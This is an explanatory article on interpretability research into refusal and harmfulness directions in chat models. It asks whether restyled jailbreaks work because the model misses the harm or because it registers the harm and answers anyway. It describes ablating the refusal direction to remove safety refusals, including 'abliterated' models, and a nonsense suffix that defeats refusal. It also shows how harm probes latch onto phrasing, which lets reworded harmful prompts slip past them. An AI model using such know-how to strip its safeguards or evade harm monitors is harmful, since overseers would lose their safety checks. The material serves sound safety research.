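# Do changes of style move harmful requests away from a language model's refusal direction?

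## What are refusal directions, and how does a prompt move along one?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activity that tracks, and partly controls, whether the model turns a request down. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help with stalking someone. In a well-known failure of this training, a model that refuses a harmful request in plain wording will often comply when the same request is put in another grammatical form, a poem, a piece of fiction or coded text. The user wants the same thing each time, and only the surface style differs, which here means grammar, register, genre, framing and encoding.

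A change of style may get a harmful request answered because the model no longer detects the harm, or the model may detect it and answer anyway. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of AI models, can try to tell these cases apart. They measure how strongly the model's activity points along the refusal direction, and along a second direction associated with harm, while it reads a prompt.

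### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters). Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP, which processes what is already there. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

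$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of token $i$, the value of the residual stream for that token at that layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes an activation entering layer $l$ as the sum of $2l + 1$ contributions (25 at layer 12), made up of the token's initial vector plus one attention output and one MLP output from every earlier layer. A researcher who reads or edits the stream at that point is therefore reading or editing the combined contributions of all earlier components.

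Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template. The template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and a few markers after it to close the turn and open the reply. The tokens of the request are called request tokens, and the template tokens between the request and the reply are called assistant-start tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last request token is the earliest place where an activation can reflect the whole request. The assistant-start tokens can also reflect it and come right before the reply, so researchers usually look for refusal there.

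### Difference in means

The standard way to find a refusal direction needs only two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at one layer and one token position, averages within each set, and subtracts:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

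Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector, which keeps only the direction. Averaging removes whatever varies within both sets, such as topic, and keeps whatever differs systematically between them. That difference should be harm, but it may include other things, such as the style in which people usually write harmful test prompts.

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and the average activation is (3.5, 4.5) for harmful prompts and (0.5, 0.5) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of a new prompt's activation with this direction is called its projection, and it measures how strongly the prompt expresses the direction. A plain harmful request at (3, 4) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while the average harmless prompt has a projection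 of 0.7. If the model refuses whenever the projection reaches 4, it refuses the plain request and answers the harmless one.

### The experiments of Arditi and colleagues

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its current form in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to their earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they first tried to trace refusal to individual components but found little more than the rough outline of a circuit. They then guessed that many kinds of harmful requests all lead to one intermediate feature, a bottleneck on the way to refusal. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

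They tested both on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the request. This gives 160 candidate directions in Llama-3 8B. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to select one direction per model. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful prompts, among those that met three conditions: adding the direction caused refusal of harmless prompts, removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and it came from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition excludes directions so close to the output that removing them only blocks the opening words of a refusal. The selected direction came from layer 12 and the first template token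 in Llama-3 8B, and from layer 62 of 80 and the last template token in Qwen 72B.

To erase a direction, the researcher subtracts from an activation its own component along that direction. This is ablation:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

An activation at (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that no later component could write the direction back in. They then gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Before ablation, the models had refused nearly all of them. In Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The two figures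 differ because some replies neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated model explained that it is round.

The opposite experiment uses steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues added the full difference vector at a single layer and gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. In the two-number model, adding (3, 4) to the average harmless activation gives (3.5, 4.5), with a projection of 5.7, well past the threshold.

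Removing the direction did little harm to the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 79.9 to 79.8, although all 13 models lost some accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. Llama-3 8B could still recite a refusal sentence when asked, so the edit had not simply stopped the model from producing those words.

It is much less clear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". In the four model pairs they examined, harmful prompts lined up with the refusal direction about as strongly in the base model as in the chat model. Base models, which have had no chat training, do refuse some harmful requests, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), citing work by Kissane and colleagues, describes their refusal mechanism as much weaker. If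 the direction meant only "refuse", one would expect base models to express it more weakly too. Arditi and colleagues conclude that safety training takes over a representation that was already there. Later work, including *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracts a distinct harmfulness direction from the last request token, and the rest of the worked example relies on having one.

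### Two ways to fall below the threshold

Suppose the harmfulness direction in the two-number model is (1, 0), so the harmfulness projection is the first number of the activation. Writing the same harmful request in two new styles gives activations of (3, 1) and (0.5, 4).

| Request | Activation | Harmfulness projection | Refusal projection | Cosine with refusal direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
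| Plain wording | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | refuses |
| Restyled, harm still registered | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 0.82 | complies |
| Restyled, harm mostly lost | (0.5, 4) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.87 | complies |

Both new versions fall below the threshold. At (0.5, 4), the refusal projection fell because harmfulness fell. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so reducing harmfulness by 2.5 reduces the refusal projection by 1.5. At (3, 1), harmfulness is unchanged, and the whole drop of 2.4 comes from the second coordinate. Someone who measured only the refusal projection might wrongly guess that the request at (3, 1) lost more harmfulness, because its projection fell further.

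Because the directions overlap, ablating the refusal direction from (3, 1) also cut the harmfulness projection from 3 to 1.44. So when ablation makes a model comply, some of the effect may come from the smaller harmfulness projection. Choosing directions at right angles does not fully solve this problem. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a second refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one. When they ablated either direction, the other weakened in later layers. The layers in between are nonlinear and can carry an effect from one direction to the other.

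Real models differ from the example in other ways. Researchers usually read harmfulness and refusal at two different tokens, whereas here a single activation supplies both. The overlap of 0.6 is made up, and in real models it varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less similar in the late layers. The example's fixed threshold at one layer is therefore a simplification. *HARC* also plotted successful attacks with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other, much as in the table. Prompts from one rewriting method still activated the refusal direction, yet the model complied, so a high refusal projection does not guarantee a refusal.

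The zero point is a convention too. Ablation sets the refusal projection to 0, but the average harmless prompt in the example sits at 0.7. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that typical activations lie far from the origin, so zero need not mean "no refusal". They instead reset the projection to the harmless average, which would move (3, 1) to (1.86, −0.52). In one recurrent language model, this version produced coherent text where plain ablation produced gibberish. A restyled prompt's projection is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where harmless prompts fall.

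Arditi and colleagues showed, in one small case, that wording alone can push a real prompt along the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions, first unchanged, then with a particular nonsense string appended that defeats refusal, and then with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction remained strongly expressed with the random string, but the effective string reduced its expression to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads (subunits of the attention components) that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the tokens of the harmful request, but with the effective string appended, they attended to the string instead.

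This result comes from one small model and one string, which was nonsense rather than a literary style. Still, it shows one way a request might move from (3, 4) towards (3, 1), when the components that would have written refusal into the stream take their input from somewhere else. Arditi and colleagues did not track harmfulness separately, but they cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which strings of this type barely changed a representation of harmfulness.

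### Projection and cosine

Many papers report the cosine between an activation and a direction, while others report the projection. The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the activation, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and measures alignment regardless of size. Comparisons of projections, unlike comparisons of cosines, therefore depend on the lengths of the activations, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out.

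Restyling could change an activation's length as well as its angle, since a long or unusual prompt may produce activations of a different size. Doubling (3, 1) to (6, 2) leaves the cosine at 0.82 but raises the projection to 5.2, which crosses the threshold. Halving the plain request's activation to (1.5, 2) lowers the projection to 2.5, even though the cosine is still 1.

A prompt's cosine with a direction can also fall while its projection stays the same, and this case matters more for the question of style. Suppose the example has a third number that measures, say, how much a text resembles verse, and that neither direction depends on it. A versified request at (3, 4, 5) has the same refusal projection as the plain one, 5, and the same harmfulness projection, 3. But its activation is longer, about 7.07 instead of 5, so its cosine with the refusal direction drops from 1 to 0.71 and its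 cosine with the harmfulness direction drops from 0.6 to 0.42. A researcher looking only at cosines could conclude that verse hides the harm, when the only change is the added verse component.

Neither measure is always the right one. *COSMIC* (2025), which presents a method for finding refusal directions, prefers cosine because it picks out shifts in direction and ignores magnitude. Components in most current models also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before they read it, so a harm signal of fixed strength has less effect in a longer activation. Raw projections are hard to compare across layers or models because activations grow as they pass through the layers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each refusal vector by the average activation length at its layer to correct for this. Both measures appear in the literature. Arditi and colleagues used cosine in the nonsense-string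 experiment, as does *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), while Chua and colleagues plot projections in one part of their paper and in another train on a cosine that they call a "cosine projection". A drop in one measure does not necessarily mean a drop in the other, so it is safest to report both.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and the number of directions

Research in this area also often uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, for example to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) explains that an AUC of 1.000 means the two groups separate perfectly. A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, but it takes steering or ablation to find out whether the model uses it.

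A probe also gives a direction, which can differ considerably from the difference in means. The difference in means runs from the centre of one group of points to the centre of the other. A probe is fitted to separate the individual points, so it gives less weight to directions in which the groups are wide and overlapping. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two on a small model's refusals and wrong answers and found a cosine of 0.46, far above the 0.02 or so expected from unrelated directions in that model but far below the 1 expected from identical ones. Two teams studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether a poem moves along "the refusal direction" because they found that direction by different methods.

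A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, a recognisable meaning. Joad and colleagues used these features to study how much different kinds of refusal have in common. They computed separate directions for eleven kinds, from refusing requests about crime to refusing questions too vague to answer, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along almost any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, and the effects differed mainly in how the refusals sounded. The sparse autoencoder results suggest that this is because the directions share a core of common features and add specialised ones.

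In Gemma 2, ablating the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, whereas ablating one built from all eleven kinds turned 81%. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of refusal directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. "Single direction" is therefore too strong a description of how models refuse, although one well-chosen direction can still strongly affect refusal. A restyled prompt may thus avoid refusal by moving along a dimension that nobody measured.

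### Three accounts of why restyling works

On the missed-harm account, the model does not detect that the restyled request is harmful, so nothing triggers refusal. The harmfulness projection should then fall towards the level of harmless requests and lower the refusal projection too, as at (0.5, 4). Researchers can test this account by steering the harmfulness projection back up to 3, which should restore refusal. It does in the example, because the activation returns to (3, 4).

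In the recognised-but-not-refused account, the model represents the request as harmful, but this does not lead to refusal. The harmfulness projection should stay about where it was for the plain request while the refusal projection drops, as at (3, 1). A monitor that measured the harmfulness projection would still catch such a request, even though the model answers it.

According to the remaining account, the instruments respond to style, so their readings cannot settle which of the other two accounts is true. It predicts that harmless requests will shift by a similar amount when put in the same style, but it does not predict any particular pair of projections. Suppose verse itself lowers the harmfulness reading by 2.5. The harmful request then drops from 3 to 0.5, which looks just like missed harm. An average harmless request drops from 0.5 to −2, so the gap between them is still 2.5, as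 it was in prose. A researcher who did not measure the harmless poem could not tell this shift from missed harm.

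## Does the model represent harm separately from the decision to refuse?

The recognised-but-not-refused account can be right only if the model represents how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. If a single quantity represented both, a request could not lose its refusal signal while keeping its harm signal, and the activation at (3, 1) in the worked example could not occur.

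The standard method of finding a refusal direction cannot settle the matter. It compares harmful prompts, nearly all of which the model refuses, with harmless prompts, nearly all of which it answers, so harm and refusal change together. The difference between the two averages splits into two parts:

$$\mu^{\text{refused}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{answered}}_{\text{harmless}} = \left(\mu^{\text{refused}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{answered}}_{\text{harmful}}\right) + \left(\mu^{\text{answered}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{answered}}_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

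The first bracket varies the model's response while holding harm fixed, and the second varies harm while holding the response fixed. The usual refusal direction combines these two differences in unknown proportions. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model wrongly answers and harmless requests that it wrongly refuses.

### Sorting requests at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected such requests for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They had observed that a model refuses a harmful request much less often when the chat template tokens that normally follow it are missing, so part of the processing that leads to refusal seems to happen at those tokens. To see what changes there, they compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token before the reply, both of which can reflect the whole request.

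The researchers sorted plainly worded requests, with no jailbreak techniques, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones each formed a cluster. At each layer, the researchers measured which cluster the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused, were closer to.

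| Request | Nearer cluster at the last request token | Nearer cluster at the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

At the last token of the request, the activations group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of the model's response, but just before the reply they group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring positions. The last request token was the only one where both the harmful requests a model accepted and the harmless requests it refused were grouped correctly by harm in all the models they tested.

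They point out that the grouping before the reply has another possible explanation. The model might still represent harm at that point but misclassify some harmful requests as harmless, and answer them for that reason. This would produce exactly the same clusters, so telling the two explanations apart requires an intervention.

For that, they computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. Adding it to harmless requests still made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction does, so ordinary steering could not show that the two directions do different things.

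### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues solved this problem by adding a question after each request that asked whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer sounded like agreement for a harmful request and like refusal for a harmless one. They then steered the model while it answered.

| Request | Answer without steering | After a push along harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
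|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction gives the stronger evidence. Adding it to an ordinary harmless request makes the model refuse, and adding it to a harmless request with the question attached changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only promoted refusing words would have made "No" more likely. The simplest explanation for both results is that the added direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, and the model then responds as the context requires.

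The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. On harmless requests, adding the direction mostly leaves the answer at "No", and Zhao and colleagues infer that the model's judgement has not changed. But "No" is both the correct answer and the kind of word the refusal direction promotes, so the model would probably give it whether or not its judgement had changed. On harmful requests, adding the direction changes "Certainly" to "No". It is more plausible that the direction triggers refusing words directly, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, than that it makes the model judge a bomb request harmless, which is what the change would mean if the answer faithfully reported the model's judgement.

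In online discussion of the work, one reader objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. In the ordinary steering experiments, "refusal rate" meant the share of replies containing stock refusal phrases, but in the inversion test it meant the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No" in the inversion test, it has failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

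The authors confirmed that the rate in the inversion test counted "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce whichever words convey refusal in the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that a steered model that wasn't told to choose between two words would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

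This exchange weakens the claim about refusal more than the claim about harmfulness. The refusal direction may be closer to a tendency to produce refusing words than to a decision to refuse. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as A and B, would help show whether steering along this direction changes the model's judgement or only its choice of word.

Models that have lost their refusals, or never had many, also provide evidence for a separate harm signal. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so they proposed basing a detector on it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 models from four families, most with around a billion parameters or fewer. They included base models, chat models and "abliterated" models,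 which are edited to remove the refusal direction. A single direction separated harmful from harmless requests in all three types. The information is therefore available without a working refusal mechanism, although the direction may partly reflect writing style.

### How the answer depends on the layer and token

Whether the two directions look separate also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found them most similar around layer 12, where they largely coincide, but almost at right angles near layer 27.

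A low cosine between the two directions does not alone prove that the model has two concepts. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token. A model that stored one harm signal in different directions at different tokens could also produce a low cosine. The evidence for two concepts therefore comes mainly from the clusters of mistaken responses and the inversion test.

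The angle still affects what a researcher can observe. Let $c$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction $\hat{h}$ and the refusal direction $\hat{r}$, and let $\hat{u}$ be the direction at right angles to $\hat{h}$ that makes up the rest of $\hat{r}$. Then, for any one activation $x$,

$$x \cdot \hat{r} = c\,(x \cdot \hat{h}) + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\,(x \cdot \hat{u})$$

In the worked example, $c$ is 0.6. The restyling from (3, 4) to (3, 1) needed a drop of 3 along $\hat{u}$ to lower refusal by 2.4 without changing harmfulness. The table shows what happens with other made-up cosines.

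| Cosine between the directions | Drop along $\hat{u}$ needed to lower refusal by 2.4 with harm unchanged | Drop in refusal caused by losing 2.5 of harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (nearly the same) | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 (worked example) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 (nearly at right angles) | 2.4 | 0.1 |

In a layer where the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide, a request's refusal projection can hardly fall without its harmfulness projection falling too. Measurements there will tend to favour the explanation that the model missed the harm, even if the model separates harmfulness from refusal in later layers. In a late layer the two projections can change independently, so measurements can show harm being recognised but not refused. But a drop in harmfulness there barely changes the refusal projection, so if the model failed to refuse because it missed the harm, that effect must have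 occurred in an earlier layer, and late-layer measurements can miss it. Two researchers could therefore test the same restyled prompts and reach opposite conclusions because they measured different layers.

The choice of token can also create a gap between the harmfulness and refusal readings. When the two directions coincide, a researcher who reads them at different tokens is taking the same measurement in two places, so any gap comes from the tokens. This matters for restyled prompts because the harmfulness reading comes from the prompt's last token, and a poem or a block of code often ends with a different kind of token from a plain question.

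Chua and colleagues plot their measurements across all the model's layers, which partly guards against a lucky choice of layer. They report that the patterns for different attacks hold throughout the band of layers where the directions separate. However, they select layers for further work using a score that is higher when harmfulness and refusal are less similar, so this selection guarantees some separation in the chosen layers.

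They also extended the analysis to five model families and found the same structure in all five while the model was replying. The separation before the reply is clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. Qwen-2.5-7B has no peak in the middle layers like Llama's, and its cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, so the description of Qwen as one of the more entangled models is puzzling. The layer-12 peak was measured in one Llama model and can't be assumed to occur in others.

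It may not hold even for another copy of the same model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took small models that had been trained several times on the same data with different random seeds, and gave them all the same safety training. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, these rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models from different runs. They measured behaviour rather than internal directions, but if which jailbreaks work depends this much on the training run, the internal geometry may depend on it too, and studies of one model per family would not reveal this.

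### Several kinds of refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are more consistent. The cosines that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma 2 9B mostly fit this finding, even though they identify eleven distinct refusal directions. The directions for refusing help with crime and for refusing hate speech have a cosine of 0.92. The low values mostly come from comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals made for other reasons. For example, the cosine between the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests is 0.13. The model seems to use much the same direction to refuse different kinds of harmful requests, and other directions when a request is unclear or beyond its abilities.

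Evidence from ablation supports the same conclusion. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from 32 carefully selected harmful prompts, Gemma stopped refusing 96% of the requests it had refused on safety or content grounds, but only 25% of those it had refused for being unclear or impossible.

The team checked whether these directions reflected the topics of the prompts instead of the kinds of refusal. A language model labelled the prompts by subject without seeing their categories, and the labels fell into 18 domains. No domain covered more than 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all eleven categories.

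They then had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to compute a direction, so that each kept its topic but invited another kind of refusal. The team computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26. For instance, Gemma originally said that human taxidermy was illegal, but after steering it said that an AI cannot perform taxidermy. Three rewritings meant to invite safety refusals raised the number of those refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, a small change for 50 requests. The other two rewritings had no measurable effect.

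The experiment partly supports the view that the directions track the reason for refusing more than the topic. It does not show what happens to a restyled harmful request, because it used the rewritten prompts to build the direction and gave Gemma unaltered ones to answer. To explain the two failures, Joad and colleagues suggest that a request the model recognises as harmful will get a safety refusal however it is phrased. They also give one direct example of rewording. A question about erasing evidence from a crime scene got a safety refusal, while a vaguer version without the incriminating words got a request for clarification. A reworded request may therefore avoid a safety refusal and still not get an answer.

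Joad and colleagues also compared the usual refusal direction in Gemma with directions built from the model's mistakes. The direction from answered to refused harmful requests (the first bracket in the equation at the start) had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.68 with the usual direction, depending on the prompts, so the usual direction does carry information about refusal. But the direction from answered to refused *harmless* requests had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the usual direction in the main comparison, and 0.39 on a separate test set. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not a general refusal axis.

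This finding fits poorly with the clusters Zhao and colleagues found, where refused harmless requests are close to refused harmful ones just before the reply. A refused harmless request is nearer in ordinary distance to the refused harmful centre than to the answered harmless centre only if its displacement from the answered harmless centre is more than $1/(2c)$ times the gap between the two centres. Here $c$ is the cosine between that displacement and the gap. At a cosine of 0.1, the displacement would have to be more than five times the gap, which seems unlikely. At 0.39, it would need to be only about 1.3 times the gap, and both findings could be true. The teams used different models and prompts, and Joad and colleagues found the direction for harmless refusals less stable than the others, so the disagreement is unresolved.

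Even refusals of harmful requests may involve several directions. The cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues consist of every direction that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis directions:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

The basis directions $b_i$ are at right angles to one another, so the search cannot return the same direction twice. An optimisation procedure looks for a set in which every combination controls refusal, and requiring the amount of each direction to be non-negative ensures that every combination strengthens it. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also finds several refusal directions, by fitting a map of many points to the activations of harmful prompts, whereas the standard method uses a single average.

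### What a drop along one direction can show

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, and a plain harmful request has projections of 4 and 1 onto the two basis directions. Someone rewrites the request as a story, and the projections become 1 and 4. A researcher who measures only the first direction sees the projection fall by three quarters. But the projection onto the direction halfway between them is still about 3.5, and the model may refuse just as firmly. The drop shows only that the restyled request resembles refused harmful prompts less in that one respect. The researcher would have to measure the other directions too to tell whether the overall refusal signal has fallen.

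The choice of prompts used to find the direction adds more uncertainty. Joad and colleagues built five directions for Qwen-7B by the same method, each from a different set of 33 prompts across the eleven kinds of refusal. Ablating the weakest direction turned 17% of refusals into answers, and ablating the strongest turned 64%. A fall along the weakest direction would therefore be much weaker evidence that refusal had failed than a fall along the strongest.

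If adding the lost amount back makes the model refuse again, that is only limited evidence that the loss had stopped it from refusing. At the strongest setting that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, adding the general safety direction made the model refuse every harmful and every harmless test prompt. At a tenth of that strength, it refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the harmless ones. So if a large addition makes the model refuse a poem, the addition may have caused the refusal regardless of how the poem affected the model.

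A more convincing test would add back exactly the amount that restyling removed along the refusal direction, then compare the result with adding the same amount along a different refusal direction. It would also make the same addition to a harmless request in the same style. If the model then refused the harmful poem but still answered the harmless one, and the other direction had less effect, the measured drop would be a good candidate for why the model had answered the harmful poem.

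## Do probes read harm, or the style in which harmful prompts are usually written?

To find a harm probe or a harmfulness direction, researchers usually take harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, which other people wrote for another purpose. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), for example, trains a harm probe on 300 harmful prompts from HEx-PHI and 300 everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the probe is about 98% accurate. But if the harmful prompts are also blunter, or more often questions, a probe can reach that accuracy by learning those differences instead of harm. A harmful request written as a poem might then get a low harm score only because it doesn't read like a benchmark prompt.

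### How phrasing gets into a direction

Suppose the first number in an activation rises by 2 when a request is harmful, and the second rises by 3 when the request is a question instead of a command. A researcher collects harmful questions, which average (2, 3), and harmless commands, which average (0, 0). The difference in means is (2, 3), so phrasing contributes more to it than harm does. To classify a new prompt, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation with (2, 3) and calls the prompt harmful if the score is above 6.5, halfway between the two averages' scores of 0 and 13.

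| Prompt | Activation | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (2, 3) | 13 | harmful |
| Harmless command | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Harmful command | (2, 0) | 4 | harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless question | (0, 3) | 9 | harmful (wrong) |

The classifier correctly labels all the prompts that resemble its training data and no others. More generally, suppose harm shifts the activation by $h$ and phrasing shifts it by $s$ along a separate axis. A harmful command then scores $h^2$, a harmless question scores $s^2$, and the threshold is $(h^2 + s^2)/2$, so the classifier misses the harmful command and flags the harmless question whenever $s > h$.

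The scores still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with the same phrasing. Harmful commands score 4 and harmless commands 0, while harmful questions score 13 and harmless questions 9. The AUC within each form is therefore 1, even though the accuracy on harmful commands is zero, because the change of phrasing has moved all the commands below the threshold. The researcher could avoid this problem by putting equal shares of questions and commands in both training sets. The phrasing would then cancel out of the difference, leaving (2, 0).

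### The evidence that probes learn phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether real harm probes have this fault. They trained a standard classifier on the last-layer activation of each prompt's last token, using seven chat models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%.

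They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes recognised at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43% of those in AdvBench. A probe on the largest Gemma model recognised none of the HarmBench prompts and 1.2% of the AdvBench ones. The probes were 79% to 95% accurate on Dolly, a harmless dataset, but a probe that labels nearly everything harmless would also score well there.

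The team also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases occur in a prompt. On data similar to their training data, these reached 84% to 100% accuracy, and most exceeded 95%. Word and phrase counts are therefore enough to separate these datasets, so a probe's high score on them is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond wording. The comparison doesn't show which cues the probes use.

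A rewriting experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence on that point. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

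For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, removing the harmful content lowered the share of prompts the probe flagged from nearly 100% to 79%. Changing the phrasing as well lowered it to 4%, so phrasing affected the probe much more than content did.

The last test used harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but many XSTest prompts are also questions, and they did not compare these prompts with harmless questions that lack alarming words.

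*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in probe AUC, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after its researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts. A probe with no information would score 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so its output still carries information about harm but with the wrong sign. The probe fails badly as a detector, but this doesn't show that the activations contain no information about harm.

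### Questions against commands

Wang and colleagues fairly conclude that their probes learned surface patterns. But the failure could come from the training sets, since the two classes differ in grammatical form. The source code of PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, describes ForbiddenQuestions as 390 questions in 13 scenarios, and the sample rows on Hugging Face are all questions. BeaverTailsEval probably consists largely of questions too, since it belongs to *BeaverTails*, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs. Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly commands, so they belong in the third row of the table above, where a probe that relies on phrasing misses the harm.

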